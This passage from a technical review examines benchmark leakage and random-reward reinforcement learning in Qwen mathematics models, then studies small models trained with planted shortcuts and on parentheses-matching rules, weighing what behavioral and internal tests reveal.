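$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} - 2\mathbf{r}_i + \mathbf{r}_{i-1}$$

where the r's are three successive positions. A network that sees two positions and predicts the third already has all the terms, so a probe could find the force even if the network never used it to make the prediction. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of motion than one that fits ellipses. Testing both on orbits that aren't ellipses, such as those of planets that pull strongly on one another, would be more informative than another probe.

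## Leaked mathematics benchmarks and reinforcement learning

Outsiders who test a large language model usually don't know exactly what its training data contained, unlike researchers who train a network on Othello games or taxi rides. A high score on a published mathematics benchmark may therefore come partly from questions the model has already seen. In 2025 some researchers used such leaked questions to explain the strange finding that a model did much better on a benchmark after training with random rewards.

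### Rewards that carry no information

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, this way, then replaced the correctness check with other rewards, some deliberately useless. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

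| What earned a reward | Change on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 tries | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing (each solution had a 50% chance of a reward) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. They also did little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions appeared after the model was trained. Rewards that didn't use correct answers changed its accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On the 2024 competition, random rewards had added 10.2 points. Each competition has only 30 questions, so ten points is about three questions.

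The training method makes the result harder to understand. For each problem it compares a group of solutions and gives solution i the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is the reward. Solutions with positive scores become more likely and those with negative scores less likely. When the rewards are random, right and wrong solutions both have an average score of zero, so the rewards cannot teach the model which answers are correct. The improvement has to come from something the model already had, which could be stored answers or a skill it wasn't using.

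### Completing half a question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the answers were memorized. In their *partial-prompt test*, they give a model only the beginning of a question and check whether it completes the question word for word and then answers it correctly. For example, given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B correctly continued with "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?" and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

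The table shows the results when the models received the first 60% of each question.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the right answer | Llama 3.1 8B completes the question | Llama 3.1 8B gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
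| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench were new when Wu and colleagues ran the test. The difference between the results on these and on the older benchmarks is very strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data. Newer models had the same problem. Qwen3-14B-Base, for example, completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions.

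The answer columns are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.6% of the complete MATH-500 questions correctly in this setup, so it was bound to do badly on partial ones. A version of Llama trained to follow instructions answered 43.6% correctly when given the complete questions, and still answered 15.0% correctly when given only the first 60% of each question.

A model can recite a question without having stored its answer. Once Qwen has written out the missing part of a question, it can try to solve the problem. If it recited 54.6% of the questions and solved those at its usual rate of 72.2%, it would get about 39% right. It actually got 53.6% right, which suggests that it had stored some answers or solutions too. But its score may also be higher because the questions it can recite are easier than average, or because an almost exact completion is good enough to solve.

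To test rewards without leakage, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions, trained on 700 of them and held back 300. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement. Wu and colleagues concluded that leakage, not mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. However, these expressions also differ from competition problems in that their answers are long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, and the model has little choice of method. If random rewards work by making a model choose a better method, they might not help with this kind of arithmetic.

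### A model that starts below its ability

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues gave it only the question, but 50.6% when they used its official chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's message. The model that Shao and colleagues trained with random rewards reached 70.8%, so the training may largely have made up for a poor prompt. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes raising the original model's score by 19.4% with meaningless filler text as the prompt and no training.

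Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores for the same models. Such comparisons can show when a paper has understated a model's starting score and so overstated its improvement.

A bad prompt could prevent a model from recalling answers or from using a skill, so this doesn't show which ability the training restored. Shao and colleagues favored the second explanation, and they call the skill *code reasoning*. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those solutions right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. When the researchers simply made every solution begin with "Let's solve this using Python," accuracy rose from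 49.4% to 64.4%.

The model also kept its accuracy when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which a table of answers could not explain. But code reasoning doesn't fully explain the model's improvement either. When they rewarded only wrong answers written without Python, the model improved about as much on MATH-500 as it had with the original wrong-answer reward.

### The Anchor-Adapter circuit

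Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for evidence of stored answers. They began with *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer of T tokens, it is

$$(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

where each p is the probability the model gives to one token of the answer, based on the question and the tokens before it.

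A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and 10 means it was as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell during training with wrong rewards, while perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. Yan and colleagues call this the *Perplexity Paradox* and interpret it as a sign that the model was losing general language ability as it gained direct access to memorized answers. Both measures rose in Llama and OLMo, and both stayed high on LiveMathBench.

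This is a behavioral test, because it uses only output probabilities. It is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks, because any training that improves a model on a set of questions would tend to make it more confident in their answers, whether it recalls or computes them. The comparison cases showed little improvement, so they cannot distinguish recall from computation.

The researchers then patched activations from the trained model into the original model, layer by layer, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Patching MLPs recovered much more accuracy than patching attention heads. Recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. In a separate analysis of the MLP weights, the researchers found that the contribution of two of the three MLP matrices peaked around layers 21 and 22.

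From these results, Yan and colleagues proposed the *Anchor-Adapter circuit*. In their account, the MLPs in layers 18 to 20, the *anchor*, trigger retrieval of a stored answer. Layers from 21 onward, the *adapters*, change the internal representation so that the rest of the network can use it. Because recovery was high in earlier layers, patching alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20. The researchers also relied on other evidence, such as the finding that activations for supposedly memorized and supposedly reasoned answers moved apart fastest in these layers.

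They used the logit lens to examine the model's attempts at one MATH-500 question. In a successful attempt, a signal appeared at layer 19, and the MLP at layer 23 strongly promoted the right answer, 4. In an attempt that gave the wrong answer, 3, later MLPs still promoted 4, but the signal at layer 19 was weaker. This fits the proposed circuit, although a model that had computed 4 rather than recalled it might also promote it in its later layers.

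### Undoing the training in a few layers

Yan and colleagues ran a more direct test on the questions they classified as leaked. They returned selected MLPs to their original weights and left the rest of the trained model unchanged.

| Version of the model | Leaked MATH-500 questions | Leaked MinervaMath questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 21–22 returned to original weights | 92% | 78% |
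| Layers 18–20 returned to original weights | 86% | 72% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

Returning layers 18 to 20 to their original weights removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. It barely affected questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The improvement therefore depends partly on these layers, but they aren't enough to produce it. When only the MLPs in layers 18 to 22 kept their trained weights, the model scored 46% on the MinervaMath questions, slightly below the original model.

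Scaling the activity of selected neurons had smaller effects. At layer 18, reducing their activity lowered accuracy on the leaked datasets by 3.8 points, and increasing it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Scaling had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench. The researchers had chosen the neurons partly because they promoted the correct answer's tokens, so scaling them should affect accuracy somewhat even if the model had computed the answers.

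They also built an audit that reduced neuron activity only when a probe at layer 19 flagged a question as likely to be memorized. The probe flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had got right only after training, and reducing the activity made 19 of the 128 answers wrong. The other 109 stayed right, either because the probe didn't flag the question or because the reduction wasn't enough to change the answer.

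The probe flagged none of the questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the researchers never intervened on those benchmarks and accuracy could not change. This is good evidence that the audit doesn't affect fresh benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the targeted neurons are unnecessary for reasoning.

### Which questions count as leaked

The main weakness is that Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. A newly elicited skill would also turn wrong answers into right ones, so using these questions to show that the improvement comes from memory assumes part of the conclusion.

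The label is also unreliable. This group should contain only questions the original model got wrong, but in the weight experiment that model scored 78% on the group's MATH-500 questions. The prompt, sampling or scoring may have differed between the two measurements, but the original model could already answer many of these questions under some conditions. The probe may also partly detect difficulty instead of memorization, because researchers trained it to separate this group from questions the model always got right.

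Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as leaked and report that the model became better at completing questions from the wrong-to-right group after training. But in Wu and colleagues' partial-prompt test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of MinervaMath questions, about the same as on the fresh benchmarks. Yet restoring the original weights of layers 18 to 20 caused a larger drop on MinervaMath than on MATH-500. Either the partial-prompt test missed leakage in MinervaMath, or these layers do something besides retrieve leaked answers.

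The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and better use of existing abilities, because the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. That is plausible, but it could also explain part of the improvement on MATH-500. Changing the weights of the anchor or adapter layers left accuracy on the LiveMathBench wrong-to-right group at 70%, as expected if those questions weren't memorized, but that group is probably very small, since the trained model got only 21 of the benchmark's 100 questions right in the audit. The questions it had always answered correctly were more sensitive to the changes, the reverse of the pattern on the leaked benchmarks.

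Llama and OLMo are limited as controls for a similar reason. They showed no sign of the circuit, but they gained almost nothing from spurious rewards, so there was little improvement to trace. The evidence within the Qwen family is mixed. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, restoring the original weights of layers 18 to 20 reduced accuracy on 38 wrong-to-right questions from 39.5% to 2.6%. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern under the logit lens, but patching did not reproduce the result from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

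The partial-prompt test had already detected the leakage using only the models' outputs. The internal analysis identified a part of the network and gave causal evidence that the weights there support part of the improvement. It can also test individual answers, whereas the completion rate only describes the benchmark as a whole. But the claim that this part of the network retrieves *memorized* answers still depends on knowing which questions leaked. Sorting questions by whether the original model could recite them, then repeating the weight experiment on each group, would make this argument much less circular.

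### Clipping and model strength

Even if Qwen had stored the answers, that alone would not explain why random rewards would bring them out. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a limit on how much a single update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but a token at 0.85 can never reach its limit of 1.02 because a probability cannot exceed 1. They argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, and they kept this explanation in the 2026 revision of their paper. Wu and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain how the model retrieves memorized answers.

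In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They estimated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Shao and colleagues had seen no comparable improvement in their main runs without clipping, though they also found that such runs varied a lot by chance.

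Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. If n of G solutions are correct, the useful signal that random rewards misdirect is on average

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 solutions, this expression equals 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it also equals 1.75 when only two are correct, so the explanation also needs the argument that strong models have fewer wrong solutions to reward by mistake. The expression also equals the useful signal that correct rewards would have provided. This analysis therefore helps explain why training is more stable for strong models, but not why random rewards would improve them.

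Their experiments are more informative. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger model also improved with random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the same leaked questions as the 7B model, did not improve similarly. Model strength clearly matters, but the Llama result doesn't rule out leakage, because Chen and colleagues note that both the base Llama model and the stronger model showed signs of contamination on MATH-500.

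### Random rewards on new problems

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that random rewards can raise accuracy without leakage. The researchers trained saved copies of OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic word problems. A copy from the end of the main training phase gained only 4.3 points on average from random rewards. The next copy they tested, from shortly after the switch to more specialized data, gained 26.8 points from a starting accuracy of 13.5%. Four of its eight runs reached accuracies between 59.0% and 77.5%.

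The model cannot have memorized answers to problems that didn't exist when it was trained, although it may have learned templates for similar ones. The effect was also very unstable across 12 copies from the specialized phase. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10. This instability may help explain why other researchers found no benefit for OLMo.

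In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23% at any evaluation. The successful runs had no real training questions, so training could not have worked by retrieving the answers to them. Mao and colleagues leave open whether it made the model better at using a skill it already had or just taught it to produce its answers more reliably.

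The choice of training prompts matters in other experiments too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random rewards on a broad range of prompts made a model's outputs more random and severely reduced its ability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reward errors, considers the cause of the Qwen gains unresolved because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

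Leakage and elicited skill can both contribute to the gains, and MATH-500 is a poor benchmark for separating them because Qwen was trained on so many of its questions. The OLMo copies that improved on new problems would make a better control for the Anchor-Adapter circuit than models that didn't improve at all. If undoing the training in a few of their middle layers also removed most of their gains, those layers would probably not be specific to memorized answers.

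## Models with a planted shortcut, where the right diagnosis is known

Yan and colleagues could not be sure which benchmark questions Qwen had memorized, so they could not fully check their account of how it recalled the answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by training their own model on data with a planted shortcut. They then know what a detector should find and can count how often it is wrong.

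Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) give the same reason in *InterpBench* for building small transformers whose circuits they chose in advance. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 of these models to grade explanations written by AI agents, because the program behind each model shows what every part of the circuit does.

Detectors can fail tests on models with a planted shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes image classifiers trained with a shortcut added at four rates. As a classifier relies more on the shortcut, an explanation method should give less weight to the real content of the image. The paper's own method did this on two datasets (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82). None of the three versions of a rival method did so reliably on both.

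### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into some of the positive reviews and another's into some of the negative ones. With names planted in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original actor's. At 1%, the model mislabeled every review with a misleading name.

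A behavioral test, swapping the names and counting errors, was enough to expose the shortcut. The researchers then used activation patching to find how it works. An early MLP adds information to the actor's name, and a few attention heads in the last layers carry that information to the position where the model chooses its label. Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points. Switching off these heads reduced that loss to 6 points and had almost no effect on reviews that kept their original names.

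The researchers turned this finding into a detector that scores each word by how far these heads use it to push the model toward one label. They compared it with LIME, a method that alters the input thousands of times and uses only the model's outputs. Both were about equally good at ranking planted names above random ones. The detector separated the two groups of scores more widely, which makes it easier to choose a cutoff, and it needed one pass through the model instead of 3,000. But the researchers designed it after studying this particular shortcut, and they don't know whether it would work as well on others.

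### Database queries without the table definition

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, make the stronger claim that internal analysis can reveal a fault that accuracy scores miss. They trained two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into database queries. For example, the correct query for "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" is SELECT website FROM backup, because the table is defined with the name "backup" and a column called "website". One copy saw the table definition with every training example, and the other never saw any.

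| Definitions in training | Definitions in test | Whole query correct | Names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The model trained without definitions still got 93.5% of table and column names right, although Habibi and colleagues say that the request alone is not enough to find them. *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset uses only 200 table names and 300 column names, and that the requests replace just half of the column names with synonyms. A model can therefore copy many names directly from the request and memorize that "url" usually means "website". This small lookup table works on the test queries because they use the same vocabulary, but it would fail on a database with unfamiliar column names.

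### The three internal checks

To find out whether each model consults the definition, Habibi and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ in one word of the definition, such as "price" in the clean version and "cost" in the corrupted one. Let d be the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the alternative. The model's sensitivity to the definition is then

$$\Delta = d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}$$

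The first check requires this difference to be at least 0.4 in size. Suppose d is 2.0 with the clean definition and 0.5 with the corrupted one. Then Δ is 1.5, and the model passes.

For the second check, the researchers take the activation at the changed word in the clean prompt and patch it into the corrupted prompt, one layer at a time. The model passes if patching a single layer recovers at least 90% of Δ. In the example, patching would have to raise d from 0.5 to at least 1.85.

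The third check is whether the model uses the same layer for different prompts. The researchers find the layer that most often gives high recovery across all the prompts, then check whether it also gives high recovery for this prompt. A pair passes only if it meets all three conditions.

The model trained with definitions passed on 76 of the 100 pairs, and the other on 59. Habibi and colleagues contrast this 17-point gap with the gap of about five points in the accuracy of names. They conclude that the internal checks identify a failure that standard evaluation cannot detect.

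### Do the checks find anything that the outputs miss?

The researchers' table contradicts that conclusion. The models differ by 22 points in whole-query accuracy (94.0% against 72.1%), more than the 17-point gap from the internal checks. One wrong name makes the whole query wrong, so small differences in name accuracy compound. If a query contained five names and a model got each right 93.5% of the time, it would get about 71% of whole queries right.

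An even simpler test is to supply the definitions. A model that knew how to use them should do better, but the model trained without them fell from 72.1% to 10.4%. This drop overstates the shortcut's effect because the model had never seen a prompt in that format. It still got 83.6% of the names right, so many failures must have come from other mistakes in the query. A cleaner test would give both models definitions with invented column names and see which model uses them.

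The first internal check is close to that test, and it is itself behavioral, because it uses only output logits. On average, Δ was 1.88 for the model trained with definitions and 0.65 for the other, according to the paper's text. (The table of results gives a smaller difference, 0.93 instead of 1.23.)

Only the second and third checks test the model's internals, and they may add little. The two prompts differ in a single word, and in the earliest layers little information about that word has moved to other positions. Restoring the activation at that word in an early layer should therefore recover most of the effect, whatever the model does with it later. Nanda calls the equivalent result before the first layer obvious in *Attribution Patching*. If early layers nearly always pass the second check, they will also tend to pass the third.

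Habibi and colleagues report that the models differ in how consistently they use particular layers. In the model trained with definitions, layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the passing pairs, while in the other model the most common layer accounted for 34%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first combines three layers and the second covers only one. The first model could reach about 90% with 30% in each of the three layers, which is less than the 34% in the other model's most common layer.

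The most serious problem is that this model had no opportunity to learn to use table definitions, yet it passed 59% of the checks meant to detect that ability. One possible reason is that language models tend to repeat words from their prompts, so changing a word in the definition changes the output even if the model doesn't treat it as a definition. Without a second model for comparison, someone could easily take the 59% as evidence of a partly general procedure.

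The five types of word change also gave very different results, with 20 pairs of each type.

| Change to the definition | Trained with definitions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym, both words used as column names in training | 55% | 25% |
| Synonym, neither used as a column name | 80% | 45% |
| Unrelated word, both used as column names | 75% | 70% |
| Unrelated word, neither used as a column name | 95% | 85% |
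| Unrelated word, one used as a column name | 75% | 70% |

Synonyms account for 13 of the 17 extra passes. With unrelated words, the models differ by only one or two pairs of each type, so those checks barely distinguish a model that uses definitions from one that can't use them.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that patching from a clean prompt into a corrupted one shows only which activations are sufficient to restore an answer, and only for prompts like those tested. Habibi and colleagues accept that their thresholds need calibration on tasks with known mechanisms. They tried several other thresholds, and the model trained with definitions stayed 10 to 20 points ahead at each one. The checks can therefore rank these two models, but a pass rate for a single model is hard to interpret.

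Harrasse and colleagues had already found a related shortcut without looking inside a model. In an earlier version of the dataset, requests and definitions used identical names. When they changed the names in one or the other, their model took table names from the definition but copied column names from the request. They introduced the synonyms to prevent this copying.

### A shortcut circuit that can disappear

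Further training can also make a correct diagnosis outdated, as ungrokking showed. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers from 0 to 19 is odd or even. The planted shortcut was to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. For 3, 8, 14, 5 and 9, the shortcut gives "even" because the largest number is 14, but the sum is 39, which is odd.

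The researchers varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut works, then tested the networks on 2,048 examples on which it always fails. A network that guesses gets about 50% of these right, while one that follows the shortcut gets close to 0%. The table shows how many of 30 training runs reached 100% at some point.

| Network | Shortcut works on 50% | On 70% | On 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
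| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Two-layer networks were more likely to learn the real rule when the shortcut was better. Chou and Hoang attribute this to *shortcut saturation*. Once a network answers the easy 90% of examples correctly and confidently, they hardly change its weights, so the remaining 10% influence training more.

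In the one-layer, one-head networks that stayed at 90%, the average pull on the weights from examples that contradict the shortcut was 8.8 times as strong as the average pull from the others. Any network that had stopped learning would show a ratio of about nine, because the total pulls from the two groups cancel out and the examples that fit the shortcut are nine times as numerous. In the two-layer, two-head networks, the ratio averaged 16.8, so only the part above nine could help explain why they escaped.

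To see what changed inside the model, Chou and Hoang measured a *circuit fingerprint* for each attention head. The first part is the rank correlation between a number's size and how strongly the head's weights favor it. A value near 1 means the head attends most to the largest numbers, as the shortcut requires. The second part measures whether the information the head passes on separates odd numbers from even ones. It cannot exceed 0.867, because many numbers share the same parity.

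In all the networks where the shortcut worked on at least 70% of examples, the first measure rose to between 0.95 and 0.99, whether or not they later learned the rule. When the shortcut worked on 90% of examples, this measure ended at 0.97 in the trapped one-layer, one-head networks but fell to 0.68 on average in the two-layer, two-head networks, where the parity measure reached 0.864 in successful runs. 23 of these 30 networks went on to get every adversarial example right, so a strong shortcut circuit early in training would have been a poor predictor of failure.

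The researchers also recorded how much attention the final position paid to the largest number in one fixed sequence. At the end of training, this share was 0.22 in the 23 successful networks and 0.62 in the other seven. But when the shortcut worked on 50% of examples, the share in the same type of network was 0.08, and none of those networks learned the rule. Low attention to the largest number can therefore mean either that a network has replaced the shortcut or that it never learned anything useful.

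Even without these measurements, the adversarial test shows which networks are trapped, as HANS did for BERT. The fingerprint adds a plausible explanation of how networks escape, but Chou and Hoang did not test whether reducing attention to the largest number would make a network learn the rule. The advantage of two layers also depends on the task. When the task was to find the remainder of the sum after division by three, and the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, a one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27%.

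### Counting answers that follow a false signal

When the planted shortcut predicts a specific wrong answer, researchers can count how often a model gives it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using transformers that evaluate nested expressions and keep only the last digit of each result. One model writes out the whole calculation and can see all of it, while a *recursive model* solves each subproblem in a separate context and passes back only the answer.

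The researchers planted signals that were visible in the full calculation but hidden from the recursive model. In one case, the result of a subproblem is z, and the main problem is to raise z to the fourth power and add another number. In training, they chose that number so that the answer was always z. If z is 3, its fourth power ends in 1, so the added number is 2 and the answer is 3. A model can get this right by copying the earlier 3. In the test, the added number might be 6, which makes the correct answer 7.

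The *shortcut rate* is the share of test answers that match the false signal. The table shows it for all six signals, with 300 test expressions for each. Before the researchers broke the link between signal and answer, the full-view model was right at least 99.7% of the time.

| Planted signal | Full view: correct | Full view: follows signal | Recursive: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an earlier subproblem | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
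| Number hidden in an intermediate step | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three intermediate results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three intermediate results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Sum of the positions where a result is zero | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer's position is odd or even | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

These rates are strong evidence because random digits would match most of the signals only about one time in ten. The last row is an exception. Its answers are true or false and the signal is always wrong in the test, so every error matches the signal and the shortcut rate adds no information beyond the accuracy. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a similar screen for text classifiers. It measures how often a model predicts a label when a suspicious cue wrongly points to it, and compares that with a baseline, which is how often the model predicts the same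 label when the cue is absent.

The shortcut rate doesn't show how a model computes the signal. Some of these shortcuts are themselves procedures, such as adding up positions, while others only require copying a number. Yang and colleagues also give an example where the shortcut is a lookup table. Suppose a model must recognize strings of zeros followed by equally many ones, and its training data contain every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so storing those two strings may be simpler than learning the rule.

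Like HANS, the shortcut rate works only for a shortcut that researchers already have in mind. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues planted no signal and tested the models on longer calculations. On those between 1.25 and 1.5 times the training limit, the full-view model got 24.5% right and the recursive model got 99.3%. The full-view model had failed to learn a general procedure, but researchers could not tell from its accuracy what it had learned instead.

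## Parentheses and question formation: predicting which rule a model will follow

Yang and colleagues tested their full-view model on longer calculations and found that it could not handle them. Often, though, people have only familiar inputs to test a model on. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's internal activity on familiar inputs can show which rule it will follow on unfamiliar ones. They trained hundreds of small transformers on data that fitted two different rules, then looked for internal differences between the models that learned one rule and those that learned the other.

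### Two rules for the same training data

Each model reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and labels it true or false. Let o(j) be the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing ones. Under the *counting rule*, a string of length n is true if

$$o(n) = c(n)$$

Under the *nesting rule*, it must also satisfy

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

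so that no parenthesis closes before one has opened. The string `(())` is true under both rules, and `(((` is false under both. The rules disagree on `())(`. It has two parentheses of each kind, so the counting rule makes it true, but the first three symbols include two closing parentheses and only one opening one, so the nesting rule makes it false.

Half of the training strings satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and half satisfied neither, so no training example or ordinary test item could distinguish the two. Both rules are general algorithms, so the experiment tests which one a model has learned, not whether it has memorized its answers. For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers used 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule. They scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a model that follows the nesting rule gets 100% and one that follows the counting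 rule gets 0%.

The 270 trained models differed in their number of layers and attention heads, strength of weight decay, starting weights and data order. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, changing only the starting weights or the data order could shift a model's score by more than 90 points.

| Layers (90 models each) | Exactly 0% (counting) | About 55% (first symbol) | At least 90% (close to nesting) |
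|---|---|---|---|
| One | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Three | 5 | 0 | 13 |

The remaining one-layer models came close to the counting rule. Most of the deeper models fell between the two rules. Two-layer models tended toward the nesting rule, and three-layer models varied most. Only three of the 270 models followed the nesting rule on every test string.

### A heuristic that familiar strings don't reveal

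The 18 models in the middle column gave nearly identical answers, so their score of 55% did not come from guessing. They labeled a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis and false if it began with a closing one, and about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing one.

These models could not have been using this heuristic on familiar strings. Every true string begins with an opening parenthesis, but so do half of the false ones, so the heuristic would get only about 75% right.

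Li and colleagues think the heuristic comes from a *vestigial circuit*, a circuit that formed early in training and that the model later learned to override on familiar strings but not on others. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had earlier gone through a phase with the same 55% score, and copies saved during that phase almost always judged strings by their first symbol. Weight decay tends to remove unneeded circuits. All 18 models that kept the heuristic had trained without it, and every one-layer model trained with it ended up counting. The researchers inferred the circuit from this behavior and did not locate it in the weights. If they are right, a part of a network that has no visible effect on familiar inputs can still determine the network's answers to unfamiliar ones.

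### Attention heads that track nesting

The models give their answer at a marker that follows the string. At that position, each attention head divides its attention among the symbols. A symbol is a *violation* if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point. A head tracks violations in a string if there is a threshold t that separates them from the other symbols, so that

$$a_j \ge t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad o(j) < c(j)$$

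where a_j is the attention to symbol j. A head also tracks violations if the reverse holds and the symbols above the threshold are exactly those that aren't violations. A *hierarchical head* does one or the other on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of symbol.

For example, the string `())(((` is false under both rules, and only its third symbol is a violation. A head whose attention to the six symbols is 0.05, 0.05, 0.7, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 tracks the violation, because a threshold of 0.5 separates the third symbol from the rest.

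Most hierarchical heads are one of two types. A *violation-detecting* head always attends more to violations. A *sign-matching* head does so only if the last symbol is itself a violation, and otherwise attends more to the non-violating symbols. In `())(((` the third symbol is a violation but the last isn't, so a sign-matching head would attend to every symbol except the third. Sign-matching heads were far more common.

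A model that only counts parentheses doesn't need to track where violations occur, so a head that tracks them suggests that the model checks nesting, although a model can also check nesting without such a head. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that transformers can process balanced parentheses with many different attention patterns, and that looking at single components can therefore mislead.

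Two layers can check nesting even with completely uniform attention. If each opening parenthesis counts as +1 and each closing one as −1, a first-layer head that attends equally to all symbols so far computes their average, which is negative exactly at a violation. The MLP can flag negative averages, and a second-layer head can check for flags at the end. With only one layer, uniform attention at the final marker gives just the average for the whole string, which is enough to check the counts but not the nesting. This may be part of why the one-layer models never learned to nest.

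### How well the heads predict the rule

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings scored above 50% on unfamiliar ones. But only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had such a head.

Li and colleagues also tested the predictors on held-out models. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one test, they fitted the predictors on 150 random models and tested them on the other 120. In the other, they held out all 30 models with a particular combination of depth and weight decay.

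| Predictor | Random held-out models | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
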